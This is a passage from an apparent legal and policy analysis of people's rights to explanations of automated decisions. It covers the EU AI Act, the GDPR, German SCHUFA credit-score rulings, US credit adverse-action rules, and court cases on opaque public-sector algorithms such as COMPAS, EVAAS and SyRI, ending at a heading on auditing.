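Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an employer would gain little by having a manager approve the software's recommendations. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the right to an explanation essential for holding companies to account. But a deployer that bought its model could describe the model's role accurately ("it ranked you 214th") without being able to say what produced the ranking.

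The right in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive contains its own right to an explanation. This seems too sweeping, since "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 can still fill any gaps the other law leaves. *Déjà vu?* compares Article 86 with the GDPR and likewise concludes that it complements the GDPR's protection.

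The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed many of the act's rules. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed the compromise on 13 May 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses in the annex now start on 2 December 2027. That is also the realistic start date for Article 86, because it covers only systems that the act classifies as high-risk, and the delay includes that classification. A claimant might still argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the rules for high-risk uses.

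### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change concerned the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. Someone might argue that an automated loan refusal is not necessary if a bank employee could assess the application. Under the proposal, the bank could have automated the decision even if an employee could have made it.

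The wider exception would have made automation easier to justify, but would not have removed the duty to explain the result. A bank that used it would still have been making a solely automated decision, so Article 15 would still have applied. Customers would mainly have lost the argument that a person should have made the decision.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved away from this idea in a February 2026 draft. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council's work as a whole for weakening the reform and giving regulators more power to interpret the law.

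Another part of the package could matter more to people like the Uber drivers. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might have used this against a driver who wanted evidence for a pay dispute. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as an offer to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. That would be harder to use against a driver with a real grievance.

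The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council will now negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the final wording of both rules could still change.

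## Explaining credit decisions in Germany and the United States

The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores arose from a woman's refused loan, but it left her without a proper explanation. Her case went back to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide what SCHUFA should have told her.

### A loan refused in 2018

In July 2018 she had applied for €5,000 from EasyCredit, a consumer loan service run by the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA gave TeamBank a score of 85.96 per cent for her. According to PPC Land, TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of a missed payment and she had met her mortgage commitments.

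The score estimates the probability that a borrower will pay as agreed, so about 14 in 100 similar borrowers could be expected not to. Anyone who reads it as a mark out of 100 would think it was good. But if those 14 repaid nothing, a lender with 100 such loans of €5,000 would lose €70,000. The score came from a model made only for EasyCredit. That model took account of TeamBank's past defaults and gave harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

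SCHUFA could have told her all this without revealing a formula. Instead it gave her only general information and said the rest was confidential. It did not claim that the score was impossible to explain.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who supervises SCHUFA because the company is based there. In June 2020 the commissioner sided with SCHUFA, accepting that disclosing the weights would deprive the company of an advantage it had gained through decades of statistical analysis. She took the commissioner to court the following month.

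### What the Wiesbaden court ordered disclosed

On 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had violated her right to information. In its 137-page decision, it required SCHUFA to explain:

- which of her personal data it had used, and whether data about her neighbourhood had affected the score
- why these kinds of data help to predict repayment
- how the factors ranked, starting with the one that influenced her score most
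- how changes to individual data would have altered the score
- why 85.96 per cent counted as a significantly increased to high risk

SCHUFA may keep its formulas secret, including the exact weights and how the model combines different facts. It also does not have to reveal which people it compared her with or how they had paid their debts.

This division is workable because SCHUFA can rank the factors and test changes by running the model, without publishing it. But the woman can't check the answers herself, so the commissioner would have to do it for her. If SCHUFA tells her that a short credit history mattered most, she can't recalculate the score without the weights, and she can't see whether the comparison group contained 200 people or 200,000.

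The judges gave weight to SCHUFA's April 2025 announcement of a new, fully transparent score. They saw no plausible reason for the company, having promised this, to keep refusing to explain the old score in detail. This argument is weaker than it looks, because publishing a new formula does not reveal the old one, and companies will be less willing to volunteer information if courts use it against them. However, the court let SCHUFA keep the old formula secret, so the company lost little by making the promise.

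The order requires the commissioner to act against SCHUFA but lets the commissioner choose how. The court also allowed an appeal, including one directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court. PPC Land points out that the ruling applies only in Hesse, but this does little to limit its effect on SCHUFA, because Hesse's commissioner supervises the company.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, in August 2025. It ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 must explain the scoring procedures it had actually applied, in enough detail for people to challenge the result.

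### Showing that the score decided the matter

On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, dealt with SCHUFA's duty to explain in four cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of every score it had given companies about him over the past year. For enquiries from one bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain the difference.

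A Dresden appeal court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly", and to explain how meaningful the score was. The Federal Court overturned the order and sent the cases back. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported the outcome as a win for the data collectors, which it formally was, but much of the court's reasoning favours consumers.

The right to an explanation depends on whether a company relied mainly on the score when it refused a contract, and the applicant has to prove this. Because applicants rarely know how a bank reached its decision, the judges created a presumption that the company relied mainly on the score. To benefit from it, the applicant has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to the company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. SCHUFA then has to cast doubt on the connection, for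 instance with evidence that the bank refused because the applicant's income was too low. At least six higher regional courts had required more proof from applicants.

SCHUFA's side could point out that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges answered that this duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. However, a score that SCHUFA calculates only to inform the consumer, and never sends to a company, does not trigger the duty.

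If the duty applies, the 2023 letter did not meet it. SCHUFA had rated types of data from "++" to "--" without explaining how it set the ratings or how much each type counted. The duty would also require SCHUFA to address obvious puzzles, such as why one bank received such different scores for the same man. The judges rejected a blanket appeal to trade secrets, though Nicolas notes that they left the Dresden court to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

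On their reading, though, the GDPR gives people no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. SCHUFA may have to tell a man that recent loans lowered his score, but he cannot use the GDPR to find out how often people with his score fail to pay. Error rates are among the easiest things to provide for any model, however opaque, so this limit has nothing to do with what SCHUFA can explain.

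Since 20 November 2026, a new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026). The Federal Court had just found almost the same wording too vague for a court order. A statute can be less precise than a court order, but someone will still have to decide how many factors "most" covers, for example three or eight.

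The rule also concerns which data a score may use. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, objected that the February draft banned address data without exceptions, and thought the draft failed to create legal certainty. A ban of this kind protects even people who would never ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could not lower their scores for having an address in a poor neighbourhood.

### A score with twelve criteria

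SCHUFA introduced its new score, which uses twelve criteria, in March 2026. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) says the old system used about 100 criteria, while PPC Land reports more than 250 possible factors. According to SCHUFA, each criterion in the new score earns a number of points, the points add up to a total between 100 and 999, and consumers and companies now see the same score.

A consumer can check such a score by hand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman has 780 points, including 80 for the time she has lived at her address and 60 for a lack of recent enquiries from companies. Moving house reduces her address points from 80 to 20, and signing up for two contracts reduces her enquiry points from 60 to 45. Her new score is 780 − 60 − 15 = 705. The move lowers her score by 60 points whether it comes before or after the contracts, and if SCHUFA had recorded the move by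 mistake, correcting the record would restore all 60.

A simple sum also gives no extra points for a combination of two factors, so the lender doesn't have to choose how to divide such points between them. She still can't tell from her 705 points whether a particular bank will lend to her, because the bank decides what score it requires and what else it considers.

### What consumers complained about

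*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. It is a qualitative study of striking cases, so it can't show how common the problems are. Some people's ratings dropped from excellent to acceptable when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed. Those who asked why sometimes got only general information, or no reply. One man was told that he would have to pay for an official certificate to correct the length of time at his address.

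Many of the other complaints came from people who understood the criteria but thought they made no sense. They lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for a short history, which anyone his age would have. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" These complaints are about what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive rules. Publishing the points made the rules easier to see but no more convincing.

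A man with more than €300,000 readily available and no debts was angry that his SCHUFA score was 695. The score did not reflect his wealth because SCHUFA holds no information about people's income or savings, though a bank can ask for both. His case does not prove that the score predicts badly, since a wealthy person can still leave bills unpaid. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* cites a consumer advice centre's view that the complaint of unfairness to young people is only partly justified, and adds that regional banks also use factors of their own.

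In a parliamentary question that the government answered on 19 May, printed by the Bundestag (2026), some politicians argued that people still depended on assessments they could hardly follow. That is hard to accept as a description of twelve sums of points, but it fits the products SCHUFA sells alongside them better.

### Scores that consumers do not see

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA had offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Hesse reports that lenders request it about 300 times a week. That is fewer than one in 5,000 of the enquiries SCHUFA handles, which total around 320,000 a day, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out. Some large customers can also buy information drawn from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has.

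SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. The new score will replace six older industry-specific scores by the end of 2028. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the banking trade press, accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 loan, but accuses SCHUFA of wasting the trust it had just begun to earn.

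These products also affect who must provide an explanation. If a bank relies mainly on the mortgage score, SCHUFA must explain that score, whether or not it is transparent. If the bank instead feeds the extra data into its own automated model, the bank makes the decision and must explain it. A consumer who receives only the twelve-part calculation may get an accurate explanation of a score that had little effect on the refusal.

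### What the new score proves

The new score is good evidence against SCHUFA's long-held position that detailed explanations threatened its business. The company now publishes the points for its main score and still sells that score to banks, shops and phone companies. At least for a standard credit check, it had a choice about how much people could understand.

SCHUFA's new score is much weaker evidence that simple models predict as well as complex ones, because SCHUFA's description of it for consumers contains no accuracy figures. An independent test could take people who borrowed on a given date, wait a year, and pair each borrower who defaulted with one who paid. With a useless score, the payer would have the higher number in half the pairs. If the payer scored higher in 80 per cent of pairs under the old score and 79 per cent under the new one, the simpler score would be almost as accurate.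 If the new figure were only 70 per cent, lenders would turn away a larger number of reliable customers or lose more money. The test would still leave out people whom lenders refused, since nobody learns whether they would have paid.

Critics long called the SCHUFA score a "black box", according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), but the old models were statistical formulas whose weights SCHUFA knew and withheld. SCHUFA's change therefore doesn't show that a neural network can be turned into a table of points. A lender with a deep network has no comparable set of twelve weights to publish, but after SCHUFA's change, it will find it harder to justify never having tried a points score.

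### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for unfavorable credit decisions since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes adverse action, for example by refusing a loan or cutting an existing customer's credit limit, must either send the person a statement of specific reasons or tell them how to request one. Congress intended this requirement partly to expose discrimination and partly to help people correct mistakes or improve their chances of getting credit.

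Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The official commentary adds that they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

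A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company uses a credit score from a credit bureau. The company must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance, plus the number of recent enquiries if that was a key factor. The same rule applies to landlords, employers and insurers. But a lender can't simply copy these factors into its own notice, because what lowered the score may not be why the lender refused the loan.

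### From a score to a reason code

Lenders usually choose the reasons from a numbered list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. With a points-based score, the reasons are easy to calculate. The commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

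Suppose that a lender requires 200 points and an applicant has 170:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 58 | 8 | 90 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 42 | 2 | 46 | 6 |
| Debt compared with income | 50 | 48 | none | 54 | 4 |

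The main reason is her short credit history under the first method and her payment record under the second. Both answers are lawful, but they suggest different next steps. Neither includes the fact that she was 30 points short. The German approach is more useful here because it emphasizes how changes would affect the result.

A neural network has no points to compare, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, often with Shapley values. It then groups related inputs under one code and ranks the groups. The grouping can change which reason ranks first. If four measures of credit card debt each lowered the score by 5 points and recent applications lowered it by 15, recent applications are the largest single input, but card debt ranks first once the lender adds its four measures together. The choice of baseline matters here too. The lender can check its main reason by changing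 that factor and running the model again.

### The Bureau's position on black-box models

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, rejected the argument that lenders need not explain credit decisions made by black-box models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Bureau took the view that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A lender that cannot do so with a particular model may not use that model for the decision. The Bureau also warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. JD Supra pointed out at the time that lenders have the same duty when they buy the model from another company.

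The American rule is strict, but it requires only a modest explanation. A lender may use a model that no one can fully follow, as long as the lender can reliably identify the few factors that mattered most to each refusal. The European rules require a fuller account, but an applicant may first have to show that an automated score determined the outcome. An American lender must give its reasons even if a loan officer made the decision.

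The following year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added detail about lenders that choose the closest phrase on the Bureau's sample form. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. "Purchasing history" is likewise too vague when a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where they shop. The circular cites a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that the lender CompuCredit reduced credit lines because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. Telling customers that such purchases led to the cut gives them a specific reason to dispute, which "purchasing history" does not.

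Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), the Bureau said that guidance is generally non-binding and that withdrawing it would reduce unnecessary compliance burdens. The Bureau was also reducing its enforcement work to what the law requires.

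Even with the circulars withdrawn, a lender that gives no specific reason because its model is too complex would have a poor defence. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act, which makes no allowance for complicated models, and the circulars could not impose legal duties. Their withdrawal does give lenders more room to argue about how accurate an estimated reason must be, and a court would have to decide that from the act, Regulation B and its commentary.

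State attorneys general and other regulators can also enforce the act, and applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But a refused applicant who reads "length of credit history" on a notice cannot easily find out that the model relied on something else. Regulators can inspect the model and rerun the application, so when the Bureau is less active, a lender that gives a false reason is less likely to be caught, though giving one is still unlawful.

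## When public bodies cannot give reasons

A public authority that says nobody can explain its system may be admitting that it has broken the law, whereas a private company may gain by saying so, because a claimant who cannot prove a fact usually loses. When a benefits office cuts someone's care or a school district dismisses a teacher, it normally has to give reasons and let the person contest them. If its software prevents this, a court can make the authority explain the software or stop using it for such decisions.

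In the United States, this duty comes mainly from the Constitution, which bars states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Welfare benefits and secure jobs count as property. Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to weigh how much the person could lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. European courts rely on the duty to give reasons, the right to an effective remedy and the right to private life.

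### A secret score at sentencing

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, is the best-known case in which a public body kept using a secret system. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

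Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the program's calculations as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighed his answers. Loomis argued that he could not tell whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, and that he and the judge had seen the same report.

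But correct answers do not guarantee a correct score. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men, and his answers could not settle the dispute. Cen and colleagues add that nobody can tell from one person's inputs and score whether the score reflects his own record, a group average or a comparison with the wrong population. Wisconsin had never tested COMPAS on its own offenders.

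The court gave Loomis no new sentence, but it restricted future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps the calculation secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
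- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

A judge can learn from these warnings to be careful with a score, but not whether it is too high or too low. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Lawyers could answer few of the judges' questions about it, and the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

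Loomis lost largely because the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, although the judge had listed the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. His assurance was harder to test than a claim about software, because nobody could have him decide the sentence again without having seen the score.

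### Teachers' scores that nobody in Houston could check

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a program sold by the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers with a result below −2 go into the lowest of five categories.

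If a teacher's pupils fall 3.02 points short of average progress and the standard error is 1.5, the result is −3.02 / 1.5 = −2.01, which is in the lowest category. If the pupils fall 2.98 points short, the result is −1.99 and the teacher moves up a category. A small data error could therefore matter a great deal, because the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

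SAS withheld its code from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher. If the district found an error in one teacher's data, it would not promptly correct the score. A correction required SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and could have changed other teachers' scores.

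In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. An appeals court had found this unfair. The Houston judge thought the teachers also needed a way to check their results, and that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

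This remedy avoids many of the disclosure disputes that arise in challenges to DNA software, because the court does not have to decide what SAS's code is worth or who may see it. SAS can keep the code secret, but the district then cannot use it to dismiss people.

The judge decided only that the teachers could go to trial on their claim to a right to check their scores. He rejected their other claims and held that a government may rationally use a blunt tool, even one that produces only marginal results, so the teachers had no separate right to a more accurate method.

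The Houston case can be reconciled with *Loomis* because an authority that relies on an unexplained result has much more to justify than one that merely considers it. The Wisconsin judge gave other reasons for the sentence and said the score had made no difference. Houston had made low scores a ground for ending a teacher's contract, and had told some teachers that it was dismissing them because of their scores.

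### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community and whose care was paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Their lawyer told the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, that some budgets had suddenly fallen by 20 or 30 per cent, and that officials had called the calculation method a trade secret. According to the Associated Press (2016), the state later offered to share the method with 12 people if they kept it confidential, but they refused.

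The secret calculation was done in a spreadsheet that started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer an assessor entered. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Anyone with the list of amounts could have checked the calculation by hand.

In March 2012, the state agreed to an injunction in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case in federal district court in Idaho. The order required the state to restore the claimants' services and give participants unredacted copies of every version of the spreadsheet. Members of the public could also obtain the method through a records request. Because the parties agreed to the order, it is weak authority on whether a state may ever treat a benefits formula as a trade secret.

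The claimants' lawyers could now examine how Idaho had chosen the amounts, and the court's decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes what they found. Idaho had started with 3,512 records but used only 733, mainly because of errors and missing data. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. Officials expected the spreadsheet to give up to 15 per cent of people too little money, but had never checked how many people actually received too little.

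Idaho had also abolished a human review that had raised 62 per cent of the budgets it reconsidered. That figure was good evidence that the programme needed a way to correct mistakes, although, like the appeal figures in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it is not an error rate for the whole programme.

The judge held that the spreadsheet was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly, to write clear standards for appeals and to explain its denials. The state also had to find a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. A care coordinator had testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, so publishing the formula would not have been enough for them to contest a cut.

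### The Arkansas care formula

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how much home care disabled people needed. Younger people could receive up to 56 hours a week and older people up to 48, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state then gave the task to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. Seven people sued, alleging that their care had been cut by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of an early ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

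A press report in the AI Incident Database describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from eight hours a day to about four. When she objected, the assessor could only tell her what the computer showed. Feldstein (2018) observed in the think-tank commentary *Automating Medical Mayhem* that even the officials responsible could not easily explain the cuts. A lawsuit produced a partial explanation. According to The Markup (2020), the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced care for hundreds of people.

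In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm, but for a different reason. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that its public notice had not described the algorithm's nature and importance before the state adopted it. The ruling therefore did not require Arkansas to give each person an adequate explanation, and the state could bring the algorithm back by following the proper procedure.

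The claimants' lawyers wanted nurses to make the decisions again. Federal officials replied that they would not approve a method as subjective as professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Their concern was reasonable, because two nurses may give the same person different hours and neither may be able to say exactly why. But a nurse with discretion can change the hours in response to an objection, which Dobbs's assessor could not do.

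### European limits on self-learning systems

France's Constitutional Council directly considered machine learning in Decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. It upheld a new law that let authorities make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm, citing the law's safeguards. An authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If the authority cannot describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. It must also be able to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case.

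The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This allows some machine learning, because an authority could train a model, test it and then stop it from changing. But a deep neural network might still fail the requirement for a detailed explanation, and the Council did not say whether a counterfactual explanation would be enough.

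The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in June 2022 in case C-817/19, about EU rules under which airlines give passenger data to the authorities. Computers check the data against databases and criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. EU law requires these criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court held that this excludes machine learning that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human intervention and review.

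The judges added that a program's opacity could make it impossible to understand why it had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong.

### Rules hidden in ordinary software

Italian teachers won a series of cases about an algorithm that assigned them to schools, sometimes far from home, and gave the posts they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the program as an administrative rule written in code. It therefore held that people must be able to learn who made the program, which data it uses and how it sets priorities, and that judges must be able to review it.

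In judgment 8472 that December, the court held that it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned posts, and that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. It also rejected the suppliers' interest in confidentiality, reasoning that companies that provide tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with that power. An Italian authority therefore cannot use its supplier's secrecy as an excuse, whereas the Houston judge was willing to protect the secret as long as the district stopped relying on it.

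Spain's BOSCO software checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The eligibility conditions are public, but the government refused to give the source code to Civio, a transparency organisation that requested it in 2018. Lower courts accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and granted access, relying on the public's right to information.

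As with DNA software, nobody could tell from the published rules whether the code followed them. Suppose the rules entitle certain pensioners to the discount, but the program rejects anyone whose file has an empty income field. A pensioner could read the rules, correctly conclude that she qualifies and have no idea why the program refused her. Someone who read the code, or tested the program with an empty income field, would find the mistake.

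The Dutch system SyRI combined data from several public bodies to select people to investigate for benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society groups suspected that it used self-learning methods, which the government denied. The Hague District Court wrote in February 2020 that it could not check whether it did, because the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough.

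Most of these systems were secret and not inscrutable:

| System | What people could not see | Who could have explained it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | How it weighed the answers and made its comparisons | Northpointe |
| EVAAS | The code and the data about other teachers | SAS |
| Idaho's spreadsheet | The amount attached to each answer | The state |
| Arkansas's algorithm | How answers became hours of care | The vendor |
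| Italian teacher assignments | How the program matched teachers with posts | The ministry or its suppliers |
| SyRI | The risk model and indicators | The Dutch government, if its description was accurate |
| BOSCO | The source code | The Spanish government |
| Self-learning passenger screening | Why it flagged someone | Possibly nobody |

Only one system in the table is truly inscrutable, and the Court of Justice ruled it out in advance. An authority that used a fixed neural network, kept good records and let people test changes to their data would raise a harder question than any of these cases did.

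### Gaming and security

The Dutch government said it had to keep SyRI's indicators secret because people could otherwise adjust their behaviour. People can do this for some indicators but not others. If a fraud model flags addresses that use very little water, someone who only pretends to live at one could leave a tap running. But knowing that the model also counts old fraud convictions would not help anyone remove theirs. An authority could therefore withhold the indicators that people can easily fake and disclose the rest.

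Idaho faced a version of this objection in 2016 over a booklet that assessors used to measure people's abilities. The publisher feared lost sales and "teaching to the test", where families learn which answers produce a larger budget. This could happen with questions such as how well someone can copy a circle. But participants could only look at the questions and answers, not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, so they had no practical way to prove an assessor's mistake.

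The judge applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's concerns. The state could limit the harm by disclosing only the pages relevant to the dispute, under a protective order. Assessors also looked at medical records, which gave some protection against exaggerated answers.

Security is a better reason for secrecy when people want to avoid detection. In C-817/19, the Court of Justice did not require authorities to reveal their screening criteria to passengers during the administrative procedure. But the authorities must explain enough for a passenger to understand how the criteria and programs work and decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security.

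Letting only the judges see the risk model would have answered much of the Dutch government's objection, because fraudsters would have learned nothing from it. But the government had not given the court any information that the court could verify.

In the BOSCO case, the government argued that publishing the code could expose weaknesses to attackers. The Supreme Court thought that outside scrutiny could also help to find and repair them. Which effect is greater depends on the program. Before releasing code, an authority can remove passwords and personal data and fix known weaknesses. The risk that applicants will game the rules is a poor objection to disclosing BOSCO's, because anyone who learns the conditions for a discount and meets them is entitled to it.

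### What changed after the rulings

Pi and colleagues found that successful challenges to AI systems were often partial or reversible, and they advise people to treat the changes that follow a victory as a separate struggle. The American cases largely support their finding.

Houston's school district made the clearest break with its teacher evaluation method, EVAAS. It ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and in October 2017 it agreed to stop using EVAAS and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

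An injunction had restricted how West Virginia set care budgets, but in 2018 a judge let the state introduce a new method. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling* reports that the new budgets followed transparent standards and that people could challenge errors and appeal.

Arkansas brought its algorithm back within months, first through an emergency rule. Griffen held the state in contempt for defying his order, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019. Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018 because the state had held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Almost 2,400 applications were waiting by then, which shows that stopping a system can also hurt people if the authority has nothing ready to replace it.

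In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another method. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the new method classified 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. A second lawsuit ended in a settlement of almost $500,000 and a promise of clearer notices and a better appeals process.

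The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI ruling and stopped using the system. In 2024, however, parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

In Idaho, the injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The state settled the case in 2016 and promised a new system, but chose an assessment tool whose developer wanted to keep the manual confidential. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state twice tried to keep the manual from participants and failed both times. The new budget system was still unfinished in September 2025.

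The Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that Judge Dale's ruling on the manual offered Idaho several options. The state could agree with the developer to disclose the manual when someone had reason to question an assessment, or it could provide independent assessors who had access to the manual and could testify. It could also look for a tool without a secret manual, though this would have been easiest before it chose the current one.

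## Auditing a system without understanding its inner workings

One option the judge gave Idaho was a small audit, in which an independent assessor would study a confidential manual and then testify about it. AI auditors check a system against stated criteria, such as whether it treats women and men equally. They can do this even when nobody can explain the system's individual outputs. They may test the system from outside, study its internals, or review the documents, logs and decisions behind it. Courts sometimes order such access during a lawsuit, but an audit can also find a problem before the system harms anyone.

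### Testing a hiring filter from outside

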